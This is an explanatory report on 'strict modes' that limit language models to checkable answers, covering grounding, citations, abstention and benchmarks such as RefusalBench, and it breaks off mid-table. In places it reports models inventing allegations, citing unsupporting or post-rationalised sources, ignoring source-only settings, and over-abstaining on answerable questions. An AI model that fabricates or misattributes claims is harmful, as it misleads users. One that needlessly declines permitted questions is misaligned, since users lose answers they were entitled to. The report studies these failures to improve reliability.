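# Strict modes for language models: restricting answers to what can be checked

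## What a strict mode is

A strict mode is a setting that lets a user or operator limit a language model to outputs that pass a stated check. The check may cover where an answer comes from, whether it cites a source, its format, or how likely it is to be right. When no output passes, the system declines to answer or returns less than the user wanted. People accept this when a wrong answer would do more harm than a missing one, as when a lawyer searches a contract or a payroll program reads the model's output without human help.

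More formally, let x stand for everything the model receives (the question, any instructions, any documents) and y for a possible output. A check C takes both and returns pass or fail. The strict mode permits the set

P(x) = {y : C(x, y) = pass} ∪ {abstain}

and nothing else. Abstention here means declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. The definition has two conditions that are easy to overlook: somebody chose the restriction, and somebody can state what the check is. Plenty of settings with reassuring names meet only the first.

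### How a model arrives at a reply

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

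This procedure does not test whether the reply is true. "One month" and "three months" are both fluent ways to finish a sentence about a notice period, and the model will give each some probability.

Those probabilities depend partly on parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its training without being given a document. Microsoft's *Data and Privacy*, a help page for its Azure OpenAI service, warns that this knowledge has gaps, since even events from before a model's training cutoff may be missing from the training data. The probabilities also depend on the text in x, and the usual way to supply that text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* divides this into two stages: a search fetches relevant passages from a collection, and the model then writes its reply with those passages alongside the question. A supplied passage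 shifts the probabilities towards its own content, but what the model learned in training remains, and this causes most of the problems with "sources only" settings.

Every reply to a factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about Swiss and German elections. Of the 1,374 replies they coded, 416 were accurate, 538 were evasive and 420 contained factual errors. If the evasive replies are counted as abstentions, coverage was about 61% and selective risk about 50%. These percentages are rough because "evasive" also included answers that came with a disclaimer. A strict mode is meant to turn wrong replies into abstentions. Over-abstention is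 when it also declines questions that the system could have answered correctly.

### One question in four modes

Suppose an employee uploads a contract and asks what the notice period is. Clause 14 sets it at three months, but Schedule 2 raises it to six for "senior staff", which the contract doesn't define. The employee is a lead analyst. The replies might run as follows.

| Mode | Reply |
|---|---|
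| No restriction | Three months, or six if you are senior staff. Many employers will agree to less if you ask. |
| Sources only | Three months, or six if you are senior staff. The contract does not define "senior staff". |
| Citations required | Three months (clause 14), or six if you are senior staff (schedule 2). |
| Fixed output form | {"notice_months": 3} |
| Answer only above 90% confidence | I can't give a reliable answer to this. |

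If the model may use only the supplied sources, it must leave out the remark about what many employers do, which may well be true but came from parametric knowledge. The remaining answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied sources support every factual claim. Requiring citations also gives the employee references to look up.

The fixed form suits a payroll program but loses the most information, because a single number cannot include the exception. Software can enforce such a form through constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break the form.

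In the last mode, the system answers only if its estimated probability of being correct is above a confidence threshold t. If it puts the chance that "three months" is right at 0.7, it withholds the answer at a threshold of 0.9 and gives it at 0.6. The sensible value of t depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Four things a check can establish

The word "verified" covers at least four different findings. An output is well-formed if it has the required form, traceable if it points to a real passage, supported if the passage backs the claim, and correct if the claim is true. Take a simpler case, a junior employee to whom only clause 14 applies:

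- {"notice_months": 3, "clause": 41} is well-formed. The contract has 22 clauses, so it isn't traceable.
- "Three months (clause 9)" is traceable. Clause 9 exists, but it deals with holidays, so it doesn't support the claim.
- "Three months (clause 14)" is supported. Last year, though, both parties signed an amendment that cut the period to one month, and nobody uploaded it. The answer is wrong.

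Real systems fail in the same places. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that Bing Chat gave poll numbers that differed from those in the source it linked, which is the clause 9 failure. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked the same product about dietary supplements and found the same failure: 54 of 540 replies had at least one citation that did not support the claim. Nearly three quarters of the links in their sample led to unverified sites such as blogs and shops, where even a faithful summary can easily be false.

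Google Cloud's service has a problem similar to the missing amendment. It lets a developer supply "fact texts" along with a question, and the model treats them as factual without checking their authenticity. If a developer supplies a false statement, the answer will be well grounded in the supplied text but false.

The four are only partly cumulative, since a higher one does not always include those below it. For example, if a model guesses "one month" and happens to be right, the answer is correct but has no source, and a sources-only mode should block it.

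### Hard and soft enforcement

Under hard enforcement, software outside the model blocks outputs that fail the check. Soft enforcement relies only on instructing or training the model to comply.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a hard mode. A developer sets a field named "strict" to true and supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields that the output must have. In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, a GPT-4o model from August 2024 matched the schema 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model without the feature. The gap overstates what blocking alone achieves, since OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better. The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so an implausible value, such as a notice period of 300 months, would still pass.

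Bing in 2023 used both kinds of enforcement. It used the soft kind to keep replies grounded in sources. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the model received top search results and a standing instruction to ground its reply in them, but could still produce statements found in none of its sources. For harmful content, separate classifiers could flag a generated reply, and the system could then withhold it.

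Hard enforcement requires a check that software can compute. A few lines of code can establish whether an output fits a schema or whether clause 41 exists. Deciding whether clause 14 supports a claim takes reading comprehension, so developers tend to use another model, which also makes mistakes. Google Cloud, for example, returns a grounding score between 0 and 1 with each answer. An operator could withhold every answer that scores below 0.8, but this would be hard enforcement of a fallible check. Checking whether an answer is correct may require evidence that no software can access.

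Users can mistake a soft mode for a hard one, because a setting on a screen does not show how it is enforced. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat agents, has a setting that turns off the agent's use of general knowledge. A Microsoft support article describes a customer who turned general knowledge off and still found it mixed into the answers. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources*, complained about another option in the same tool, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the option is designed only to set which sources the search prefers. Plain instructions may also fail. At an online Microsoft event in January 2025, an employee suggested writing "Do not use general knowledge" into an agent's rules, and a participant who tried it on the spot reported that the agent still used general knowledge. These are individual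 complaints, with no failure rates.

### What a strict mode is easily confused with

A safety refusal also leaves the user without an answer, but the system declines because it judges the request harmful. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent's maker controls the two kinds of refusal separately, with a switch for general knowledge and a content moderation level that runs from Lowest to Highest. Higher levels produce fewer answers. With general knowledge off and moderation at Lowest, an agent could decline to name the capital of France but still discuss a violent crime described in a police file it was given.

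People more often confuse a strict mode with a low temperature. Before picking a token, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model without the contract gives "one month" a probability of 0.5, "three months" 0.3 and "two months" 0.2, and the correct answer is three months. At T = 1, the model replies "one month" half the time. At T = 0.5, that rises to about 66%, and as T approaches 0, it approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the replies more consistent, but in this case it also makes them more likely to be wrong.

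UT Dallas' *How to Tune Conversation Parameters* recommends a low temperature for summaries and a high one for slogans, which is reasonable advice for controlling variety but doesn't add a check on the answers. In *Strict RAG implementation via .required tool calling and temp=0*, a question on Apple's forum, a developer confuses controlling variety with checking answers while trying to make Apple's built-in model take every answer from the app instead of its training. Forcing a tool call makes the model fetch the app's text, and a temperature of 0 makes its choice of words repeatable, but the reply can still go beyond the fetched text.

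Some models are cautious by default. The 538 evasive replies in the Bing election study came from the chatbot's standard setting, and no voter had asked for caution. The caution was also inconsistent. When asked about controversies around candidates, the chatbot sometimes found nothing and sometimes invented allegations of corruption. Without a stated check, users have no standard for judging such behaviour and no way to adjust it.

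"Strictness" has a different meaning in Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft feature for RAG, where the strictness setting controls how aggressively the system discards retrieved passages as irrelevant. The setting filters the model's input but does not restrict its output.

### Who sets the mode

End users, administrators and developers can each restrict what the system uses, and in office software their controls are often layered. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the end user can switch individual sources such as emails or files on and off, but web search is available only if the organisation's IT administrator has allowed it. A developer who builds an agent for the same product writes a settings file, called a manifest, which can limit web search to as many as four named sites and lists which of the agent's capabilities the user may change. The employee with the contract may therefore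 be working under restrictions that somebody else chose. All these controls limit what the system may fetch, but they don't determine whether the reply stays within what it fetched.

### Bing's conversation styles and a present-day slider

The best-known early consumer example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. Within weeks Microsoft added three "chat tones": Creative for longer, more descriptive answers, Precise for shorter, more search-focused ones, and Balanced in between. Windows Central's *Bing Chat can now switch between tones* reproduced the on-screen text, which also described Precise replies as "factual and concise, prioritizing accuracy".

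OnMSFT reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the product, attributed the differences to differently trained models and different prompts. According to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*, by August 2023 Creative and Precise ran wholly on GPT-4, while Balanced ran on a mixture of models. Microsoft had announced a loosely enforced style for Precise but no check that its answers had to pass, so Precise did not meet the definition of a strict mode given above.

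When AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics shared their early findings, Microsoft recommended Precise for sensitive topics. They had collected data only from Balanced, so they could not test this advice. Between July and September 2023, Liu and colleagues put 180 questions in Japanese to each style, asking whether 30 supplements worked against six conditions, and compared the replies with physicians' assessments of the evidence. Creative was right 65 times, and Balanced and Precise 57 times each, a difference well within chance. Precise also called a supplement effective in 45% of its replies, against 29% for Creative, although the physicians had found good evidence for only three of the 180 pairings. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, a study of a different task, found that Precise tended not to choose a single option. The supplement result does not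 support the promise on the screen, but it rests on one subject and one run per question, which is too little to rank the styles in general.

Few people chose the setting. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reported Parakhin's estimate that 60 to 70% of use was in Balanced, the default, and about 15% in each of the others. In July 2024 the styles began to disappear from the product, by then renamed Copilot. BrittneyRobertson (2024) reported the loss on Microsoft's forum in *Conversation Styles Missing*. In a parallel thread, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user passed on Microsoft support's explanation that the company wanted to spare people the "cognitive overhead" of choosing and have Copilot pick the model itself. Copilot still works roughly this way. According to Microsoft (2026), the consumer version determines whether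 a request needs material from the web and automatically selects a model to respond, though users can also choose between models for some kinds of work.

Some more specialised products still have controls of this kind. docAnalyzer, a service for questioning one's own documents, has a source-adherence slider, which it explains in *Tune how strictly answers stick to sources*. At the high end, answers come almost entirely from the user's documents, with many citations and an explicit notice when the documents lack the answer. At the low end, the model fills gaps from general knowledge. Users set a default for their account and can override it for a single chat. This is much closer to a strict mode than Precise was, because a reader can check an answer against the documents to see whether it complies. However, the company describes the slider as "strong guidance, not enforcement" and says it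 does not rule out invented content. For high-stakes claims, docAnalyzer advises asking the chat to quote the source verbatim, which gives the user exact words to search for in the document.

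## Answering only from supplied sources

Anyone can check a verbatim quotation by searching the source for it. Most answers paraphrase, though, so a sources-only mode needs a definition of when a passage supports a claim written in different words.

One widely used definition comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues. Take a statement s, a time t and a set of passages P. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading s as of time t. The time matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The statement must also make sense by itself. Nobody can test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to, so Rashkin and colleagues first expand each sentence to the meaning it has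 in the conversation. An answer y is then grounded if every claim in it passes:

grounded(y, P) ⇔ for every factual claim s in y, "According to P, s" holds

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that scores answers against supplied facts, and it states the requirement more strictly. The facts must wholly entail each claim, and a partly supported claim counts as unsupported. The Chinese version, *使用 RAG 检查接地情况*, gives the example of a claim that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975. The names are right but the year is wrong, so the whole claim fails. The service treats each sentence as one claim, so splitting a sentence in two could change how much of an answer counts as supported. Google built the service to respond within half a second so that a chatbot can check every reply and filter out any that look unsupported.

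### Hard cases

People can accept either definition and still disagree about particular claims. In the table below, the musician and the film runtimes come from Rashkin and colleagues, Bob and Ali come from *Sufficient Context* (2024) by Joren, Zhang and colleagues, and the conflicting revenues come from *RefusalBench* (2025) by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues.

| Supplied text | Claim | Grounded? |
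|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His first solo album came out in November 1968. | He was 25 when it came out. | Yes, by subtraction |
| Three "Lord of the Rings" films run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. | The trilogy lasts 9 hours 18 minutes. | Yes, if the reader may add, convert and know what the trilogy is |
| The notice period is three months. | The notice period is 90 days. | No |
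| Bob's mother was born in New York. | Bob was born in New York. | No |
| Ali lives in Paris. Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. | Ali lives in France. | Yes, with some geography |
| The notice period is three months (out of date). | The notice period is three months. | Yes, but false |
| One passage puts revenue at $10 million, another at $12 million. | Revenue was $10 million. | Disputed |

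Harrison's age appears nowhere in the text, but it follows from the two dates. The facts can also come from separate passages. If one passage names Alice as Bob's mother and another gives New York as the birthplace of all Alice's children, Joren and colleagues accept that Bob was born there. They rule out inferring a connection that the text doesn't contain.

Converting units is harmless when the conversion is exact, as with minutes and hours. But three consecutive months can last from 89 to 92 days, so changing a contract's "three months" to "ninety days" adds a claim that the contract doesn't make. An employee who relied on it could give too little notice.

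It is harder to settle whether a model may use common sense to fill gaps in its sources. Texas has its own Paris, and Ali's case depends on knowing that no train runs from Texas to France. Joren and colleagues allow this inference because it is almost certain. The film total depends on knowing that these three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues warn that such background knowledge varies from person to person. A mode that banned every outside fact would have to reject both answers. If it allowed obvious facts, somebody would have to decide which facts qualify.

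A false answer can still be grounded if its source is wrong. Google Cloud, for example, accepts "fact texts" without checking them. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures, and Joren and colleagues explain that a check that doesn't test for truth has the advantage that it can run while the system is in use, when nobody has the right answer to compare against. But a sources-only mode can be no more reliable than the documents somebody chose for it.

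The definitions don't work well when sources conflict. If one passage puts revenue at $10 million and another gives a different figure, the $10 million claim still meets Google's definition, which requires support from one or more facts. Defining support as entailment doesn't help, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every claim. Joren and colleagues class contradictory passages as insufficient for an answer, and Muhamed and colleagues expect the model to decline. For most users, a better reply would give both figures and name the passage behind each, since "one report puts revenue at $10 million" is true to the sources whichever figure is right.

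### Instructions and fine-tuning

The simplest way to ground a model's answers in supplied sources is to instruct it to use only those sources. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known subjects, and the model answered 83.7% of them correctly without passages or the restriction. When Fasolino supplied three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It also followed the instruction when the search failed to find a passage containing the answer. For example, it declined to name the team that the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, although it could otherwise do so.

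This is a perfect score for soft enforcement, but it comes from one model and 37 distinct questions. Off-topic passages are also the easy case. The results below are much worse for passages that are about the right person or company but lack the requested fact.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Google Cloud expands grounding capabilities on Vertex AI*, Gokturk (2024), a Google Cloud vice-president, announced a "high-fidelity mode" that used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google had fine-tuned to focus on the customer's documents. The mode attached sources to sentences and returned confidence scores. Gokturk explained that RAG answers typically merge the supplied text with what the model learned in training. This may suit a travel assistant, but banks, insurers and healthcare companies often need answers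 from the supplied text alone. Gokturk promised fewer invented statements but gave no error rate.

Google has probably discontinued high-fidelity mode, at least in that form. It launched the mode only as an experimental preview. In April 2026, Google Cloud's guide to the same service did not mention the mode and used Gemini 2.5 Flash in its examples. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* later gave October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for the main Gemini 2.5 models, which are newer than the model behind the mode. Google does not seem to have announced the mode's withdrawal, so this conclusion rests on its absence from the guide.

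Joren and colleagues tried a more direct kind of fine-tuning, replacing some of the answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. One of them, Mistral 3, abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

### Context-aware decoding

A different approach leaves the model alone and changes how software picks each token. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the model calculates its next-token probabilities twice, once with the supplied passages and once without them. Write q for the question, c for the passages and y₍<t₎ for the text so far. The software then picks the next token yₜ from a new distribution:

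p̃(yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | c, q, y₍<t₎) × [ p(yₜ | c, q, y₍<t₎) / p(yₜ | q, y₍<t₎) ]^α

The ratio in square brackets is above 1 for tokens that the passages make more likely and below 1 for tokens they make less likely. α sets how strongly this ratio changes the probabilities, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The new logit is (1 + α) times the logit with the passages, minus α times the logit without them.

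In the earlier temperature example, a model without the contract gave "one month" a probability of 0.5, "three months" 0.3 and "two months" 0.2. Suppose that with the contract these become 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The contract has helped, but "one month" is still ahead. At α = 1, each new probability is proportional to the square of the second number divided by the first:

- one month: 0.45² / 0.5 = 0.405
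- three months: 0.40² / 0.3 = 0.533
- two months: 0.15² / 0.2 = 0.113

After rescaling, "three months" leads with about 51% to 39% for "one month".

Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a 2023 model, a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two". To measure this problem, they used a test in which researchers had replaced the name of the correct person or place in each document with a random one. A model that relies on the document should answer with the replacement. The largest LLaMA they tried did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Today's chat models have had such training too, so their gain would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's.

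The method applies the same α to every question, whether or not the model and the passages disagree. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises it for this. Researchers have since proposed variants such as AdaCAD, which adjusts for such disagreement, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) continues the work on related decoding methods.

Context-aware decoding helps when a source contradicts what the model learned in training. A more serious limit for a strict mode is that it doesn't make the model abstain when the sources lack the answer. If the passages have no bearing on the answer, the two sets of probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. As Shi and colleagues note, α then has no effect, and the model answers from its training as usual.

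### A direction inside the model

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) looks for the point inside a model that determines whether it follows a supplied text or its training. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B false statements such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital, and added an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. Each pair of prompts counted as a success only if the model answered "Paris" when told to ignore the statement and "London" when told to rely on it. After fine-tuning on this task, the model succeeded on 95% of pairs.

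A model of this type processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. By copying numbers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, Minder and colleagues found that layers 12 to 16 register which instruction applies, while later layers retrieve the answer. Then they searched layer 16 for a single direction u, a fixed pattern across the list, that carries the choice. Setting it by hand means replacing h with

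h′ = h − (u · h)u + m u

This replaces the model's value along u with m. The researchers used m = 6 to make the model follow the text and m = −6 to make it follow its training.

The fine-tuned model still got 83% of pairs right without the instruction, when only this one value was set. The ordinary chat version of Llama, which had never been trained on the task, got 73% right using the same direction, well above what the written instruction achieved. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

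Setting a single number gets 83% of pairs right, but about one in six is still wrong. Setting it also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model normally lack. The method works best when the model can copy its answer from the text. If the question is (5 + 1) / 2 and the text falsely states that the result is 7, the model can repeat the 7. If the text states only that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to use that false sum and do the division itself, which it does less reliably.

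### Why the switch leaks

Each of these methods changes how much parametric knowledge influences the answer, but none removes that knowledge. Without it, the model couldn't read the sources. Training taught the model what "notice" means in an employment contract, how to divide by two, and that Marseille is in France. All of this is stored in the same weights, and nobody has found a separate store of facts that software could disconnect without damaging the model's ability to read.

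Microsoft gives a similar explanation in its support article about the Copilot Studio customer whose agent mixed in general knowledge even though the setting was off. It suggests that the system "may not effectively compartmentalize knowledge sources" and that the setting may not be working as intended. Microsoft recommends confirming that the setting is off, checking that the agent relies only on the chosen source, reviewing the logs and watching for topics that trigger the problem, but none of these steps would stop an ungrounded reply from reaching the user.

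Wong's complaint about "Search only selected sources" concerns a different leak. Wong had selected a single Excel file for one step of an agent's conversation, but replies still drew on a SharePoint site (a company document store) attached to the whole agent, even though general knowledge was already off. The Microsoft moderator said there was no "hard isolation" between the two levels and suggested removing the site, building separate agents, or extracting the data beforehand and inserting it directly.

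Those remedies should work, because a model can't quote a private document it never received. Software can fully control which documents a model receives, but not its use of knowledge in its weights.

Supplied text can also keep a model from using knowledge that would have helped the user. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports cases in which a model answered a scientific question correctly from training alone but got it wrong after retrieving passages. How often this happened varied by model. One suggested cause is that instruction training teaches models to defer to text the user provides, even when it is misleading.

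### When the passages lack the answer

Leakage matters most when the passages cannot answer the question, because the model must then either abstain or draw on something other than the passages. Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, and the researchers used it to sort questions from three public collections by whether their passages were sufficient. In one collection, Musique, more than half of the questions had insufficient passages.

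Models abstained less often when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers where they should have abstained.

Even when the passages were insufficient, 35 to 62% of the models' answers were correct, depending on the model and the collection. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some reflect mistakes by the models that did the labelling. In other cases, the model filled a gap from its training. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a correct answer needed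 outside knowledge.

Joren and colleagues treat a correct answer drawn from the model's parametric knowledge as a success, because their ideal system combines that knowledge with the passages. A sources-only rule forbids such an answer, so an operator who tests a sources-only mode by counting correct answers will give the model credit for breaking the rule.

The same disagreement affects how to use a sufficiency check. Joren and colleagues reject blocking every answer when the passages are insufficient, because that discards correct answers. They feed the check's result into a small statistical model along with the language model's own confidence, and abstain when the combined score is too low. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10%. But for a strict mode, blocking every answer that lacks sufficient passages is closer to what the operator asked for. The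 mode would still need a grounding check on the reply, since a model can fail to use sufficient passages.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether models notice problems with their sources. Their benchmark measures abstention rather than safety refusals. They started with 100 questions, each paired with a single source document, that the leading models could all answer. Four of these models then altered the questions or documents, using 176 kinds of edit in six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts can't settle.

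Each edit had mild, medium and severe versions. A competent model should still answer after a mild edit, but after a medium or severe one it should decline and choose the correct reason code from a list. This produced 1,600 test items, and a similar procedure with several documents per question produced 1,506 more. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

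Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet did best with one document, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Models got no credit for declining with the wrong reason, so these scores understate how often they declined when they should have. Many models gave "missing information" as a catch-all reason. For a user who only wants protection from unsupported answers, a wrong reason is a much smaller failure than a wrong answer. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the four models that wrote and vetted the test items, which may have helped them.

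A model that rarely gives unsupported answers may still decline too many questions it should answer. With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Every answerable item contained a mild flaw, so the model could well decline ordinary questions less often. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78).

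Muhamed and colleagues conclude that larger models do no better at this, but their figures are mixed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored about three times as high as the 8-billion one, while Qwen scored below 17% at every size. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet to reason longer before answering added less than one percentage point to its score. The training method made a clearer difference. Models trained on pairs of better and worse replies consistently beat versions trained only to imitate good examples, by a factor of 3.4 at one size.

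### Checking an answer by changing the names

A grounding check compares the answer with the sources, so it doesn't show whether the model used them. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing the names. Suppose the question is who runs Procter & Gamble and the passages discuss only its products. The model may recall a chief executive from the company's name alone. When an invented name replaces the real one, the passages are just as informative, but the model can no longer use the name to recall the answer.

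The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the original question, giving ŷ.
2. Software finds the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, and replaces each consistently with an invented one of the same type. Call this substitution π.
3. The model answers the altered question from the altered passages, giving ŷ^π.
4. Software reverses the substitution in that answer, written π⁻¹, and compares the result with ŷ.

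Nguyen and colleagues repeat this for k = 3 sets of invented names and take the share of matches:

score = (1/k) × Σ 1[π⁻¹(ŷ^π) = ŷ]

The system abstains if the score is below 0.60, so at least two of the three altered versions must agree with the original answer.

In one example, the question is what was found in Los Angeles. The passage mentions a mammoth fossil and says that visitors can see mammoth remains in Los Angeles, but not that anyone found them there. The model answered "mammoth fossil". When invented names replaced those of the city and the scientist, the model reported no information all three times, and the system abstained.

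They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a newer model than those in the other studies. On a set of questions whose passages never contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5.1% of the time when they prompted it directly. A prompt that encourages abstention, taken from another benchmark, AbstentionBench, raised this to 38.7%, and the name-changing test raised it to 70.1%. An adaptation of Joren and colleagues' sufficiency check did about as well, at 70.7%, but it made GPT-5.1 decline 49.6% of the questions in a set that it could mostly answer, compared with 0.5% for the name-changing test.

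The 5.1% abstention rate is far below the perfect abstention that Fasolino found in a much smaller model. The two results don't conflict, because Fasolino used passages on unrelated subjects and an explicit fallback reply. A newer model doesn't seem to be safer by default either, since Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small, which Nguyen and colleagues also prompted directly, abstained 24.7% and 28.8% of the time. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and current models may do better or worse.

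In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen and colleagues compared methods on 200 unanswerable questions that they had picked because two of the methods scored them as safe to answer. Those two, the sufficiency check and a method that asks the model repeatedly and looks for disagreement, abstained 11% and 9% of the time, against 71% for the name-changing test. Because of how the questions were picked, this gap is less impressive than it appears. The fairer comparison is with the best rival method that wasn't used to pick the questions, which abstained 31% of the time.

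The test also applies a stricter standard of grounding than Joren and colleagues do. If it replaces Paris and Marseille with invented towns, the model can no longer infer that Ali lives in France, so the system would probably abstain on an answer that they accept. An operator who wants no outside facts at all might prefer this. The test requires four answers for every question, and Nguyen and colleagues limit it to questions that depend on names. It isn't meant for mathematics or how-to instructions, where there may be nothing to rename.

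## What a citation shows and what it does not

A citation shows readers where to check the grounding of an answer. An ideal citation points to a real passage that supports the claim, and it is faithful, meaning that the model drew the claim from that passage.

A cited page can support an answer without having influenced it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, the search returns a page stating that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. The model had already learned the answer in training, and may have cited the page only because it agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and call the behaviour post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.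 The answer and the link look the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the citation is faithful.

This makes little difference to somebody who checks the Berlin answer against the page, but it matters more for answers that nobody checks. A model might give a notice period of three months because that was common in its training data, and then cite clause 14, which happens to agree. If the next contract sets four months, the same process produces a wrong answer with a citation attached. A model that searches for documents supporting its answer may also pass over those that contradict it.

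### How software keeps the pointer real

A model without a search tool has to write web addresses from memory. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave valid addresses only 40 to 70% of the time. Software can prevent invented references by supplying the references itself.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes how this works:

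1. The developer sends documents and turns citations on. Software cuts the text into sentences, unless the developer has already divided it into chunks.
2. The model receives the chunks along with the question.
3. The model writes its answer and adds references to chunks in a fixed format.
4. Software turns each reference into a location in the document and copies out the text found there.

In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The claim that the grass is green comes with a pointer to characters 0 to 20 and the text of the first sentence. The model doesn't retype that sentence, so it can't misquote it.

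In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Readers can follow a valid pointer to the cited passage, but the passage may not support the claim. By November 2026, Anthropic had dropped the guarantee and described the feature as returning the exact passages that support each claim, although copying a passage exactly doesn't ensure that it does. The newer documentation also warns developers who extract data fields that the API guarantees neither a value nor a citation for each field, and advises them to check for both in their own code. In this report's terms, enforcement is hard for where a citation points, but soft for whether the model cites anything and whether the passage supports the claim.

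When Anthropic (2025) announced its citations feature, it quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That result is plausible because the software's design prevents most invented sources and broken formatting, but readers can learn little from it about how often the cited passages support the claims.

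In April 2024, the software engineer Matt Yeung described deterministic quoting, a pattern similar to Anthropic's Citations feature. Willison (2025) explains in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that the answer comes with quotations that software copies directly from the source, so the model cannot alter them. Developers previously had to build this themselves, but Anthropic's feature does the difficult part for them. Willison's test shows why exact quotations are useful. Claude wrote that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4, but it did not name the ranking. The attached quotation identified it as the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

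OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* guide tells developers to label each document, block of text or line, and to instruct the model to put the right label between special markers. It recommends blocks as the default, since whole documents are imprecise and line numbers are harder for the model. The guide also suggests the instruction "Never invent source IDs", but the model may not follow it. The guide's sample code checks that each label has the right form but not that it matches a supplied source, so a label for a nonexistent file would get through unless the developer added that check.

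### Citation recall and citation precision

Checking support requires somebody, or another model, to read the passages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that most later work uses in some form. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support:

recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need support

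They count every sentence about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support:

precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that support their whole sentence. P is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations support all of it together but none supports all of it alone.

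Suppose an employee asks what happens on resigning, and the model gives this five-sentence answer with six citations:

| Sentence | Cited | Support |
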